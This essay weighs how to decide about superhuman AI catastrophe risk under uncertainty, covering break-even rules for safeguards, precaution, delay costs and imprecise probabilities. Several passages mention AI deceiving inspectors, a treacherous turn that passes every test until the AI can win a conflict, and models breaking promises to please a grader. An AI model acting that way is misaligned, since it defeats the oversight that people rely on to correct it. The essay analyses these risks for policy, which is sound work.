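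More experiments of the same kind help less if their results may not carry over to superhuman AI. Ten independent results, each as strong as the first, would raise the credence to 99.9% for someone who was sure that they carried over, but only to 75% for someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that none of them do. Ten equally strong results in the other direction would lower the second person's credence only to 25%. Experiments on present systems therefore can't justify near-certainty on either side until people have better grounds for thinking that the results carry over.

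Ord and colleagues recommend checking whether a risk argument correctly predicts smaller and more common accidents. AI researchers could do something similar by writing down predictions of each new model's behavior before it appears, based on their theories and the last model's results. If those predictions kept coming true as models became more capable, the forecasters would have a track record of extrapolating successfully from weaker systems to stronger ones. But that record couldn't include the first AI capable of winning a conflict with humanity, and Bostrom's treacherous turn would come at that point.

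## Unequal stakes and precaution

Governments and companies have to decide what to do about superhuman AI while the evidence is still poor, so they risk making one of two mistakes. One reply to the symmetry objection is that these mistakes have very different consequences, even if distrust of intuition favors neither alarm nor reassurance. Guarding against a danger that doesn't exist would waste money and delay useful technology, but people could lose everything by ignoring a real one.

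This reply is about what to do and gives no reason to change one's credence in catastrophe. A family that buys fire insurance hasn't learned anything about the wiring in their house. Some people who fear AI talk as if the size of the possible loss made it more likely, and some sceptics resist every safeguard because they think accepting one would concede that catastrophe is coming. Rendall and colleagues avoid both mistakes when they write that even someone who thinks the fears are probably unfounded would be foolish to ignore the danger.

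### When a safeguard is worth its cost

Suppose a catastrophe would cost L, and a safeguard costs c and removes a fraction r of the risk. If the probability of catastrophe without the safeguard is p, the safeguard prevents an expected loss of p × r × L. It is worth having if that is more than c, which means if

p > c / (rL)

If L is 100, c is a percentage of everything at stake. A safeguard that sacrifices 2% and halves the risk is then worth having if p is above 2 / (0.5 × 100), or 4%. Two people who put the probability of catastrophe at 3% and 5% hardly disagree about AI, and both think catastrophe unlikely, but only the second should want the safeguard. If it sacrifices 10%, the break-even probability rises to 20%.

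Some safeguards also add risk. A country that slows its own AI companies might hand the lead to a more careless rival, and a ban might push the work into secret laboratories. If a safeguard raises the chance of catastrophe by s through some new route, it has to prevent enough harm to cover that too:

p > (c + sL) / (rL)

At the original cost of 2, a safeguard that adds one percentage point of risk breaks even at 6% instead of 4%, and one that adds five points breaks even at 14%.

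The least certain number is usually r. Whether inspectors would notice a superhuman AI deceiving them is a question about superhuman AI, so the domain argument applies to r as much as to p. If a safeguard that people expected to halve the risk reduces it by only a tenth, the break-even probability rises from 4% to 20%. Someone who distrusts intuitions about catastrophe should therefore also distrust the intuition that a particular safeguard would obviously work.

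### Losses that nobody can undo

People usually make new technologies safer after accidents. Car makers added seat belts after many people had died without them, and courts make companies pay for the harm their products do. Neither method works after a catastrophe that leaves nobody able to redesign the technology or sue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls the legal liability of AI companies a vital tool but thinks it isn't enough on its own, because the incentives don't line up.

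When one choice is irreversible and the other isn't, waiting can be valuable even if going ahead has a positive expected value. Suppose superhuman AI would bring a benefit of 20 if it is safe and a loss of 100 if it is dangerous, and the chance that it is dangerous is 10%. Building it now has an expected value of 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100, or 8, which is better than never building it. But suppose people can wait a year, losing 2 either way, and will know by then whether it is dangerous. They would build it only if it was safe, so waiting has an expected value of 0.9 × 20 − 2, or 16.

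The extra value comes entirely from what people learn. If they learn nothing and build it anyway, waiting is worth only 6. If the year's research never raises a false alarm, waiting beats building now as long as the research has more than a 20% chance of exposing the danger.

This is a fairly easy requirement, but a year of testing might not meet it. An AI that behaves well only until it is strong enough to win a conflict could pass every test that year. Waiting helps most if researchers use the time to work on methods that might reveal an AI's goals, and least if companies release the same system later.

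### Price's low bar

Price's principle is that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before we can ignore it. This follows from the break-even rule, because doubling L halves the probability at which a safeguard becomes worthwhile. Price thinks educated people overlook it because it has no catchy name, unlike "correlation is not causation", so he suggests "big bang, low bar". Emergency rooms already follow the principle when they examine many people with harmless chest pains to avoid sending home one who is having a heart attack.

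Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded after its launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. Cold weather the night before had damaged the elastic seals (O-rings) in its booster rockets. Engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied the seals, had warned of such a disaster six months earlier, and on the day before the launch they argued for hours that launching was too dangerous. Thiokol's managers at first recommended a delay, but they overruled their engineers after NASA officials objected.

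NASA's management told the commission investigating the Challenger disaster that it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, found that NASA engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100 launches. Suppose that postponing a launch is a thousandth as bad as losing the shuttle and its crew, and removes half the risk. Postponing is then worthwhile if the risk is above 0.2%. The engineers' figure is five times higher than that threshold, and management's is 200 times lower. Everybody knew that an explosion would be far worse than a delay, but deciding whether to postpone also required a sound estimate of the risk, which the engineers were best placed to give.

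Those people are harder to identify for superhuman AI. Price acknowledges that Thiokol's engineers had designed the part that failed, whereas nobody has yet designed a superhuman AI, and that major figures take both sides of the debate. He still thinks wrongly dismissing the danger would be so harmful that those who want to set it aside need a much better case than those who want to investigate it.

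That seems right for investigating the risk, which takes few resources. Price also suggests basing the acceptable level of risk on commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident per 10 million flights. He calls this a very crude upper bound for AI that could threaten the whole species. As a condition for building superhuman AI, this standard ignores the potential benefits, which might include curing most diseases and so be much greater than what a passenger gains from a flight. Physicists could show that a particle collider met an even stricter standard because cosmic rays had already caused similar collisions without disaster. Nobody could currently offer comparable evidence for AI, even if it were safe.

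Yudkowsky and Soares believe that catastrophe is close to certain if anyone builds superhuman AI, but they don't think the case for action depends on that. On the If Anyone Builds It website, they write that someone who can say only that the odds may be fifty-fifty already has far more than enough reason for an aggressive international response. The break-even rule supports them if the response would work. At even odds, a measure that halves the risk is worth up to a quarter of everything at stake. A measure that removes only a tenth of the risk is worth at most a twentieth, which might not outweigh the harm of a military confrontation. They seem aware of this problem, since they add that a response by people who don't understand the arguments would probably be badly targeted.

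### Pascal's mugging

If a big enough loss can justify a safeguard however unlikely that loss is, something seems to have gone wrong. Philosophers illustrate this with a story called Pascal's mugging, named after Blaise Pascal, who argued that the chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God. An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and says that he will otherwise use magic powers to torture a trillion people. You are almost certain he is lying, but however small a probability you give his story, he can name a number of victims large enough to make handing over the wallet look like the better bet. In the break-even rule, making L a million times larger likewise lowers the threshold for the first safeguard from 4% to one in 25 million.

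Price replies that we should consider the expertise of the people raising the concern, and that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Even most sceptics give probabilities that aren't tiny. The superforecasters' median for extinction was 0.38%, and people wear seat belts on trips where a serious crash is much less likely than that. Price's reply doesn't work against someone who puts the chance at one in a million, though that person should first ask whether their reasons justify such a low figure.

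A more general answer is that the stakes are usually enormous on both sides. If a safeguard adds any risk of catastrophe, making the catastrophe worse also makes that added risk worse. As L grows, the break-even probability in the second formula approaches s / r instead of zero. A safeguard that halves the existing risk but adds one percentage point isn't worth having if p is below 2%, whether the catastrophe would kill a thousand people or a trillion. Paying the mugger might encourage him, and some other magician might punish people who give in to threats, so you have no idea whether paying makes mass torture less likely. With AI, there are at least ordinary reasons to expect that testing a system before release does more good than harm.

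Many philosophers avoid the mugging by limiting precaution to realistic threats. This limit is sensible, but people who accept the domain argument can't dismiss a threat as unrealistic just because it feels absurd, since that would mean relying on the intuition they distrust. They can ask instead whether somebody has described a way it could happen, whether people who have studied the question give it a meaningful probability, and whether milder versions of the problem have already appeared. The mugger's threat fails all three tests, but the danger from AI passes them. Some models, for example, already break promises when doing so seems likely to please a grader.

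### Precaution against precautions

The precautionary principle has many versions. Under a weak one, which governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective measures against a serious or irreversible threat. Few people would object to that. The strong version, as the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing principle* describes it, isn't limited to serious or irreversible damage and reverses the burden of proof, so that anyone whose activity creates a possible risk has to show that the activity is safe.

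The legal scholar Cass Sunstein rejects the strong version of the precautionary principle. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), he argues that it "leads in no direction at all", because every choice creates some risk, including doing nothing. For AI, the principle would forbid a company to build a superhuman system that might kill everyone. It would also forbid a government to stop the company, since people might then die of diseases the system could have cured, or in a war over enforcing the ban. The principle seems to give clear advice only to people who consider one of these dangers and ignore the others.

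The break-even rule avoids this paralysis by counting the risks on both sides, but it needs a probability. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains, some philosophers see precaution as a rule for choosing when people are uncertain or ignorant, whereas standard decision theory works best when they can assign probabilities. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed such a rule in 2006, drawing on John Rawls. Gardiner's answer to the charge of paralysis is that people should choose the option with the least bad worst case, but only under certain conditions:

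1. They have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. They care relatively little about what they could gain beyond the least that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options could have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes they are considering are realistic.

For AI, the disputed condition is the one about gains. Someone healthy and comfortable might care little about getting a miraculous technology a year sooner, so the rule could justify a year's delay for them. Hardly anyone is indifferent to never having a cure for cancer or Alzheimer's disease, so the rule doesn't justify a permanent ban. For a patient with a few months to live, it may not justify even a short delay. Gardiner's conditions prevent the principle from ruling out everything, but partly by excluding the hardest cases, which then need some other rule.

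*There is no core to precaution* argues that no single decision rule captures precaution, and that a handful of practices from navigation together match our intuitions better than Gardiner's rule does. A ship's captain in fog might slow down, post a lookout and sound the horn without working out the worst case for each. This approach is useful for AI policy because a government can likewise require testing, inspections and a slower pace together. But captains know from long experience that these practices work, and nobody has tried them on superhuman AI.

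It can also be reasonable to give bad outcomes extra weight even when their probabilities are known. Buchak (2023), in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, calls this attitude risk-avoidance and distinguishes it from ambiguity-aversion, which is pessimism about probabilities that nobody can determine precisely. One simple risk-avoiding rule squares the chance of escaping the worst outcome, so a 98% chance counts as only about 96%. Under that rule, the safeguard that costs 2 and halves the risk becomes worthwhile when the risk is about 2%, instead of 4%. Two people can therefore agree on every probability and cost and still reasonably disagree about the safeguard, though in this example their thresholds differ only by a factor of two.

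### What delay costs

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* warned that catastrophe was the likely default, but he has since made the most detailed case against waiting too long. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares developing superhuman AI to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, rather than to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing aging.

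His simplest model compares building superintelligence now with never building it. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, they would live about 1,400 more years on average. If x is the chance that it kills everybody immediately, building it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

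which is true for any x below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence gave people only 20 extra years, for a total of 60, the same reasoning would put the limit at 33%.

Few people propose never building superintelligence. Bostrom notes that even Yudkowsky and Soares seem to want it eventually, after a very long delay. He therefore also models how long to wait if safety research keeps reducing the risk. In his model, launching as soon as possible is usually best when the initial risk is low. When the risk is higher, it is best to wait, typically for less than ten years. Very fast safety progress favors an earlier launch because a short wait is enough, and so does very slow progress because a long wait achieves little. If the risk is extremely high and research barely reduces it, never launching is best.

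If the benefits are as large as Bostrom assumes, waiting another year is worthwhile when it raises the chance of success by a larger percentage than it reduces the number of people who live to benefit. If people have 40 years left on average and the death rate is constant, 2.5% of them die each year. With a 20% risk of catastrophe, a year's wait would then have to lower the risk by about 2 percentage points. But 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.8% of the world's population a year, so the wait actually has to lower the risk by only about 0.6 points. A model with a constant 2.5% death rate therefore overstates the deaths during a short delay by a factor of about three. The error is smaller for long delays, because the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age.

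Delay also leaves other dangers in place. Bostrom thinks humanity already faces some risk of extinction, which will probably grow as other powerful technologies appear. He thinks a well-behaved superintelligence could help prevent wars and counter new biological weapons. If these other dangers carry a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, and superintelligence would remove that risk, a ten-year delay adds about one percentage point of risk. This added risk is s in the break-even formula, so a ten-year delay that halves the risk from AI can't be worthwhile unless that risk starts above 2%.

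All this counts only the interests of people alive now. On that view, rushing makes most sense for the old and the sick, who may not live to benefit from a later launch. It can also tempt people in charge. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* found that risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, and that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to accept even more. If future generations also count, a few years' delay matters very little compared with losing the whole future. Bostrom argued in 2003 that from this wider point of view even very long delays can be best if they make extinction less likely. In his preface to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he warns that the best timing overall also depends on other important factors.

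The mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58, worries that an AI apocalypse will kill him before he turns 65. In *Full speed ahead*, he calls the case for speeding up AI "abhorrent" in the present circumstances. Someone who thinks the initial risk is very high, and that research will slowly reduce it, could use Bostrom's own model to argue for a long wait, so Häggström and Bostrom needn't disagree about the value of a long life.

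Under many of the assumptions Bostrom tried, the best plan is to develop superhuman AI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. Researchers would be more likely to learn something during that pause because they could study the actual system instead of guessing about it. The plan assumes that companies could contain a very capable system during the pause and would still be willing to pause with the benefits so close. Bostrom also warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

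### From a prohibition to a 90-day wait

The Future of Life Institute released the Statement on Superintelligence on October 22, 2025, and gives its full text in *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that people can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, over 50,000 people signed, including five Nobel laureates and public figures from both the left and the right. One signatory emphasized in Asia Times that the statement called for a global ban, not a temporary pause like the one an open letter requested in 2023.

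The statement puts the burden of proof on those who want to lift the ban, without giving a probability of catastrophe. Experts' estimates range from effectively zero to 99%, so there is no scientific consensus on safety, and under the statement's terms the ban would stay in place. Sunstein's objection applies here, because the statement requires evidence that superintelligence is safe but not that a ban is. Its supporters can answer that people could lift a ban later but couldn't reverse an extinction. The strength of that answer depends on how long the ban would last, which the statement doesn't specify, because people would give up far more under a 50-year ban than under a two-year one.

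Amodei wants a slowdown without a general halt. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. In November he outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside AI companies. It would also impose a waiting period, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company couldn't use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. A qualified agency could make the wait much longer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He also objects to treating the danger as a roll of the dice with fixed odds, since the odds depend on how carefully people build and govern AI. In terms of the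 break-even rule, he expects careful development to have a high r, which his critics doubt.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) supports the waiting period but thinks it is too short. His organization, the AI Futures Project, estimates that the waiting period would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years, much longer than America's lead over China. He would therefore pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would resume as slowly as possible without falling behind.

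Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the only sensible thing to do is stop. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, says that Amodei is offering to slow to about 85. He is particularly scornful of the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted as an experiment. Lifland expects that wait, if Anthropic keeps it up, to delay AI that can do most white-collar work by about four weeks, which is small but not negligible. The fog comparison also leaves out any reason for the trip. A driver taking a dying passenger to hospital would have a reason to keep driving, though slowly, and Bostrom thinks we are all in that passenger's position.

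Other critics think the proposal goes too far. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called it "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's leaders shape the rules to suit themselves. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report his argument that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, especially if they sell only one family of models, but that these costs are too high for the many small custom models that businesses use.

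This is a reasonable objection to testing and auditing rules that cover everyone, because a start-up might pay as much for an audit as a giant does. It is much weaker against the waiting period, which restricts only companies with a new model far ahead of earlier ones. Lawmakers could also limit the audits to such companies, although VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates worry about small models too, since people can download and modify them. Sacks may be right that the rules would help Anthropic. That is a reason to examine who pays for each safeguard and whether it would work, but it doesn't affect how likely a catastrophe is.

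### Cheap and expensive safeguards

We can compare such proposals by letting the 100 points of L stand for the lives of the roughly 8 billion people alive today, so that one point is 80 million lives. If a 90-day wait delays the benefits of superhuman AI by five months, about 26 million people will die during the delay, or 0.3 points. AI wouldn't prevent all those deaths as soon as it arrived, but if it would have prevented a tenth of them, the loss from waiting is 0.03 points. About 1.2 billion people would die during a 20-year worldwide ban, and if AI would have prevented half of those deaths, the loss is about 8 points. The money for outside testing and inspectors might otherwise have saved 80,000 lives, or 0.001 points. The fractions of risk removed in this table are guesses.

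| Safeguard | Cost (c) | Share of risk removed (r) | Risk added (s) | Worth it if catastrophe is likelier than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing and inspectors | 0.001 | 2% | none | 0.05% |
| 90-day wait | 0.03 | 5% | none | 0.6% |
| 20-year worldwide ban | 8 | 50% | none | 16% |
| 20-year worldwide ban that leads to secret projects | 8 | 50% | 5 points | 26% |

On these numbers, even the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week study, whose median forecast was 0.12%, should support testing and inspectors. The AI experts' 3% is high enough to justify the 90-day wait, while the superforecasters' 0.38% is slightly too low. The worried participants' 20% justifies the ban only if the ban adds little risk of its own. Anyone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 50% should support the ban in either case, unless it would be much less effective than the table assumes.

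Other assumptions would change these thresholds a lot. If AI would have prevented every death during the 90-day wait, the threshold for the wait would be about 6%. If testing removed only a thousandth of the risk because a superhuman AI could fool the testers, the threshold for testing would be 1%. The ban would still have a much higher threshold than the other two because it would sacrifice so much more.

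Counting future generations makes the biggest difference. If it makes a catastrophe a hundred times worse but leaves the harm from delay unchanged, the ban with no added risk is worthwhile at any probability of catastrophe above 0.16%, so even the superforecasters' estimates would justify it. The ban that leads to secret projects is still worthwhile only above 10%. People who care most about the distant future therefore have the strongest reason both to support a long ban and to make sure it doesn't lead to secret projects.

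## The case for agnosticism, and what it would mean in practice

To decide whether a safeguard is worth adopting, people need to compare the probability of AI catastrophe with the safeguard's break-even point, and agnostics think nobody has a good estimate of that probability. But people who say "I don't know" about AI catastrophe can mean different things. Some assign it a probability of one half. Some hold an imprecise credence, which is a range of probabilities instead of a single number. Others suspend judgment and give neither.

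The difference matters when someone has to choose. The safeguard that sacrifices 2% of everything at stake to halve the risk is worthwhile only if the risk exceeds 4%. A person with a credence of one half should clearly want it. A person whose range runs from 1% to 50% has no clear answer, because the safeguard is worthwhile at some of those probabilities but not others. A person who has suspended judgment has no probability to compare with 4%.

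### One half

In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander argues that someone who has never heard the words "bloxors" and "greeblic" should put the probability that bloxors are greeblic at 50%. He is applying the principle of indifference, which is that people should give possibilities equal probabilities when they have no reason to favor any of them.

That seems right for bloxors, because "greeblic" and "not greeblic" are equally meaningless to you. It works less well for AI, where the answer again depends on how someone divides up the future. The principle gives catastrophe a probability of 1/2 if the possibilities are catastrophe and no catastrophe, but 1/3 if they are catastrophe, stagnation and flourishing. Someone could also give even odds to a catastrophe in each of the seven decades from the 2030s to the 2090s, assuming humanity has survived to the start of that decade.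 The chance of reaching 2100 without a catastrophe is then 1 in 128, so the probability of catastrophe is over 99%.

Listing the possibilities more carefully doesn't always help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes an argument by the philosopher Jake Chandler, who points out that people can often measure the same thing in two ways. Suppose you know only that AI will take between one and ten years to go from human level to far beyond it. If you treat every length of time in that range as equally likely, the chance that it takes less than two years is 11%. If you instead treat every speed as equally likely, where speed is the share of the distance AI covers per year, the chance is 56%. Both measures describe the same process, and you know equally little about each.

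Almost everyone knows more about AI than about bloxors. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal imagines asking a friend, Ed, for the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years. Ed knows little about volcanoes, thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that nothing will happen, and says 5%. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, or 700 times lower. Ed knew that such eruptions are rare, but he ignored this to sound humble.

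There are no past cases of superhuman AI from which to estimate a probability, so an estimate that sounds humble could be too low or too high. But people do know something about earlier technologies, how companies behave and how current AI systems respond to training. Alexander, whose own figure is 33%, thinks any departure from 50% needs a specific argument, but someone who understands the question and still says 50% needs one too.

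### A range instead of a number

It might be better to express ignorance with a range of credences than with a single number. Imagine one coin that has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses, and another that may be bent and that nobody has tossed. Many people would give heads 50% for both coins, but they have much more evidence about the first. The philosopher James Joyce represents this difference by giving heads a credence of 50% for the tested coin and the whole range from 0 to 100% for the untested one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares such a range to a committee whose members each hold a precise credence that fits the evidence.

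People seem to treat unknown odds differently from known ones. In a problem from Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, which suggests that they think red is more likely. But they would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests that they think blue is more likely. No single set of probabilities fits both choices. Someone who gives blue a range from 0 to 2/3, and who dislikes unknown odds, can make both without contradiction. People could also make these choices because they suspect that whoever offers the bet has rigged the urn, so the choices are only modest support for using ranges.

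Ranges can also come out of precise numbers. Say that a company has a 60% chance of releasing a superhuman AI without adequate testing, and that the AI has a 50% chance of having motives that conflict with ours. If nobody knows how these are related, the probability of both, P(A and B), can be anything that satisfies

max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B))

which here means from 10% to 50%. Multiplying the two gives 30%, but that is correct only if they are independent, and a careless company might well be likelier to get both wrong. As titotal recounts, the forecaster Nate Silver made a mistake of this kind in 2015. He gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of the Republican nomination by assuming a 50% chance of surviving each of several stages, but a candidate who gets through one stage is probably strong enough to get through the next.

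Thinking harder won't necessarily narrow the range. Weirich, in *Rational Choice Using Imprecise Probabilities and Utilities*, holds that reflection can't make up for a lack of information, so an imprecise probability may stay imprecise until new information arrives. This fits the domain argument, because if nobody has experience with superhuman AI, even clever people could argue about it for years and still have no grounds for a precise probability.

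The average of a range depends on how people spread their credence over it, which weakens the objection that they could simply average it. For a range from one in a million to 20%, spreading credence evenly over the percentages gives an average of about 10%. Spreading it evenly over the orders of magnitude, so that a tenfold difference counts the same anywhere in the range, gives about 1.6%. The safeguard that breaks even at 4% is worthwhile at 10% but not at 1.6%. The same problem arises when people divide up the future in different ways.

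### Choosing with a range

The table shows the expected loss, out of 100, for three options: doing nothing, the safeguard that costs 2 and halves the risk, and a half-measure that costs 1.2 and cuts it by a quarter.

| Chance of catastrophe | Do nothing | Half-measure | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 1.95 | 2.5 |
| 4% | 4 | 4.2 | 4 |
| 50% | 50 | 38.7 | 27 |

Someone whose probability range is 1% to 50% needs a rule for choosing a policy. *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares several. A cautious person can use gamma-maximin, which means choosing the policy whose worst expected loss across the range is smallest. That is the safeguard, with a worst expected loss of 27, compared with 38.7 and 50 for the other policies. An optimistic person can instead compare the policies' smallest expected losses and choose to do nothing, which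 has a smallest expected loss of 1, compared with 1.95 and 2.5 for the others.

Other rules are more permissive. Under E-admissibility, people may choose any option that is best on at least one probability in the range. They may do nothing, which is best if the probability is below 4%, or adopt the safeguard, which is best if it is above 4%. The forum post *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?* describes another rule, maximality, under which people prefer one option to another only if it has the higher expected value on every probability in the range. They may choose any option unless they prefer another one to it.

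The permissive rules disagree about the half-measure. It is never the best option, because doing nothing is better up to 4.8% and the safeguard is better above 3.2%. E-admissibility therefore excludes it, but maximality permits it because neither alternative beats it across the whole range. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues contrast these rules in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* and discuss the limits of comparing options two at a time. A compromise between two policies can be worse than at least one of them whatever the truth is, which matters because officials who can't decide are often tempted to split the difference.

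An imprecise credence can't guide a decision without a decision rule, and the rule can matter more than the range. Under the cautious rule, an agnostic who puts the risk between 1% and 50% acts just like an alarmist who is certain it is 50%. That agnostic would support even the 20-year ban that leads to secret projects, because it breaks even at a risk of 26%. Under the optimistic rule, the same agnostic acts like someone who puts the risk at 1%. Bradley defends imprecise probabilities in a thesis on scientific uncertainty, but came to largely negative conclusions when applying them to decisions about climate change.

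The philosopher Adam Elga raised another difficulty that also applies to AI policy. Suppose one measure gains 15 points if AI is dangerous and loses 10 if it is safe, and another gains 15 if AI is safe and loses 10 if it is dangerous. An agnostic whose probability that AI is dangerous ranges from 0 to 100% could reject each measure when it came up, because its expected value might be anywhere from −10 to 15. But adopting both guarantees a gain of 5. Philosophers still disagree about whether a good decision rule must forbid rejecting both. The practical lesson for an agnostic government is to consider such measures together. For example, it could weigh an emergency shutdown system for data centers alongside faster approval of drugs that AI discovers.

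### Hume and the suspense of judgment

The classic case for suspending judgment comes from David Hume's *Dialogues concerning Natural Religion*, published posthumously in 1779. One character, Cleanthes, argues that the world's order shows that a mind designed it. Philo, the sceptic, answers that on subjects suited to human reason, one view usually convinces people and the others look absurd. He adds that on a question as remote as the origin of the world, a hundred contradictory views can all bear some resemblance to experience. His reply is close to the domain argument.

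Philo then improvises such a view. A finite number of particles, moving forever, will eventually fall into every possible arrangement, and an arrangement that can sustain itself will last and look designed. Cleanthes objects that this doesn't explain conveniences we could have survived without, such as a second eye or camels in the desert. Philo admits this but points out that Cleanthes' theory also conflicts with experience, since nobody has ever seen a thought move matter without a body. He concludes that "a total suspense of judgement" is the only reasonable response.

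Philo still puts the odds at a thousand or a million to one against any particular system, his own included. Those odds don't determine how likely it is that some mind or other designed the world, just as Cowen's low odds for each AI scenario don't determine how likely catastrophe is.

Agnostics can also draw on Hume, who held that people learn what causes what from experience and can't work it out by reasoning alone. Whether superhuman AI would cause a catastrophe or be harmless is a question about cause and effect, so on Hume's view a long theoretical argument for either answer deserves less trust than observations of real systems. A superhuman AI would also have to learn from experience, so it might be unable to plan a takeover just by thinking. Experiments take time, and that would limit an AI that needed new biology more than one looking for weaknesses in software, which it could test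 in seconds.

Philo also says that the sceptic can always attack and never has a position to defend. This was reasonable in a conversation about the origin of the world, because nobody had to act on the answer by a certain date. Suspending judgment can similarly mean refusing to bet at any odds, and a bystander could turn down both sides of Caplan's bet with Yudkowsky. A government can't do the same with AI, because it will either let companies build superhuman AI or try to stop them, and it will have to defend what it does.

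### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against the numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor tried to turn this kind of scepticism into advice for governments. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they say that people can base a probability on past cases, which they think are missing for AI, or deduce it from a model. Sherlock Holmes uses a model when he puts his chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds. He has worked out that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel, so he is unsure only which bust contains it, but nobody has a comparable model of AI.

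Narayanan and Kapoor think all that remains is "feelings dressed up as numbers". They point to the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, where a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction at 12% or more and a quarter of the superforecasters put it at almost zero, a difference of at least a hundredfold. They object only to governments restricting people's freedom because of such forecasts, not to forecasting as research or to companies using the forecasts.

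Defenders of forecasting answer that people who avoid numbers still make estimates but state them less clearly. "Very unlikely" can mean 1% to one person and one in a million to another. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves find numbers useful. When Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%, they replied that this was about a thousand times too high to count as optimism. That implies a limit of around 0.015%, which would be hard to convey in words.

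Changes in a forecast can also be informative. Forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a Russian invasion of Ukraine a 34% chance in mid-December 2021 and 70% by February 11, 2022, 13 days before it began. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept this example, since wars have happened many times and they think geopolitical forecasting works reasonably well. But they expect little evidence about AI catastrophe that could change forecasters' minds, so a shift in the average forecast might reflect only a change in mood.

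Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules inflate risk estimates. Under one common rule, a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens gets an infinitely bad score, so an unsure forecaster does best to report the mean of the values they consider possible. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the median might be closer to what we mean by someone's true belief. If a risk seems equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 10%, the median is 0.1% and the mean is about 3.4%. But the mean is the right figure for deciding on a safeguard, because a one-in-three chance of facing a 10% risk is itself a risk of over 3%. Their stronger complaint is that nobody knows which values to include in the calculation.

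### Whether their policies fit their doubts

Narayanan and Kapoor reject attempts to put a number on the risk of extinction from AI. They recommend policies that make sense across a range of estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. They also say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. A reader objected in a comment on the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident that restrictions would raise it. The reader added that good policies should also help if the risk is high.

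In a footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor say that the burden of evidence is asymmetric because people who want restrictions use high estimates to justify them. That gives those people a reason to defend their estimates, but it doesn't support the claim that restrictions would backfire. That claim is a forecast about AI risk and needs its own evidence.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue against nonproliferation, meaning attempts to limit who can obtain powerful AI. They say the necessary knowledge is already widespread, so governments would need increasingly harsh measures to enforce the limits. If the limits left thousands of products relying on a few models, a single flaw would expose them all, much as worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Only researchers inside a few companies would have the access they need to study the models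 properly.

These arguments are about companies, governments and software, which people know well, so the domain argument does little to weaken them. But the overall effect of restrictions also depends on how dangerous a superhuman AI would be in many hands, and we can't learn that from the history of Windows. Narayanan and Kapoor partly concede this, saying that promoting competition and openly releasing models would help if AI is a normal technology, but might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They still recommend pursuing such policies cautiously, while preparing to change course.

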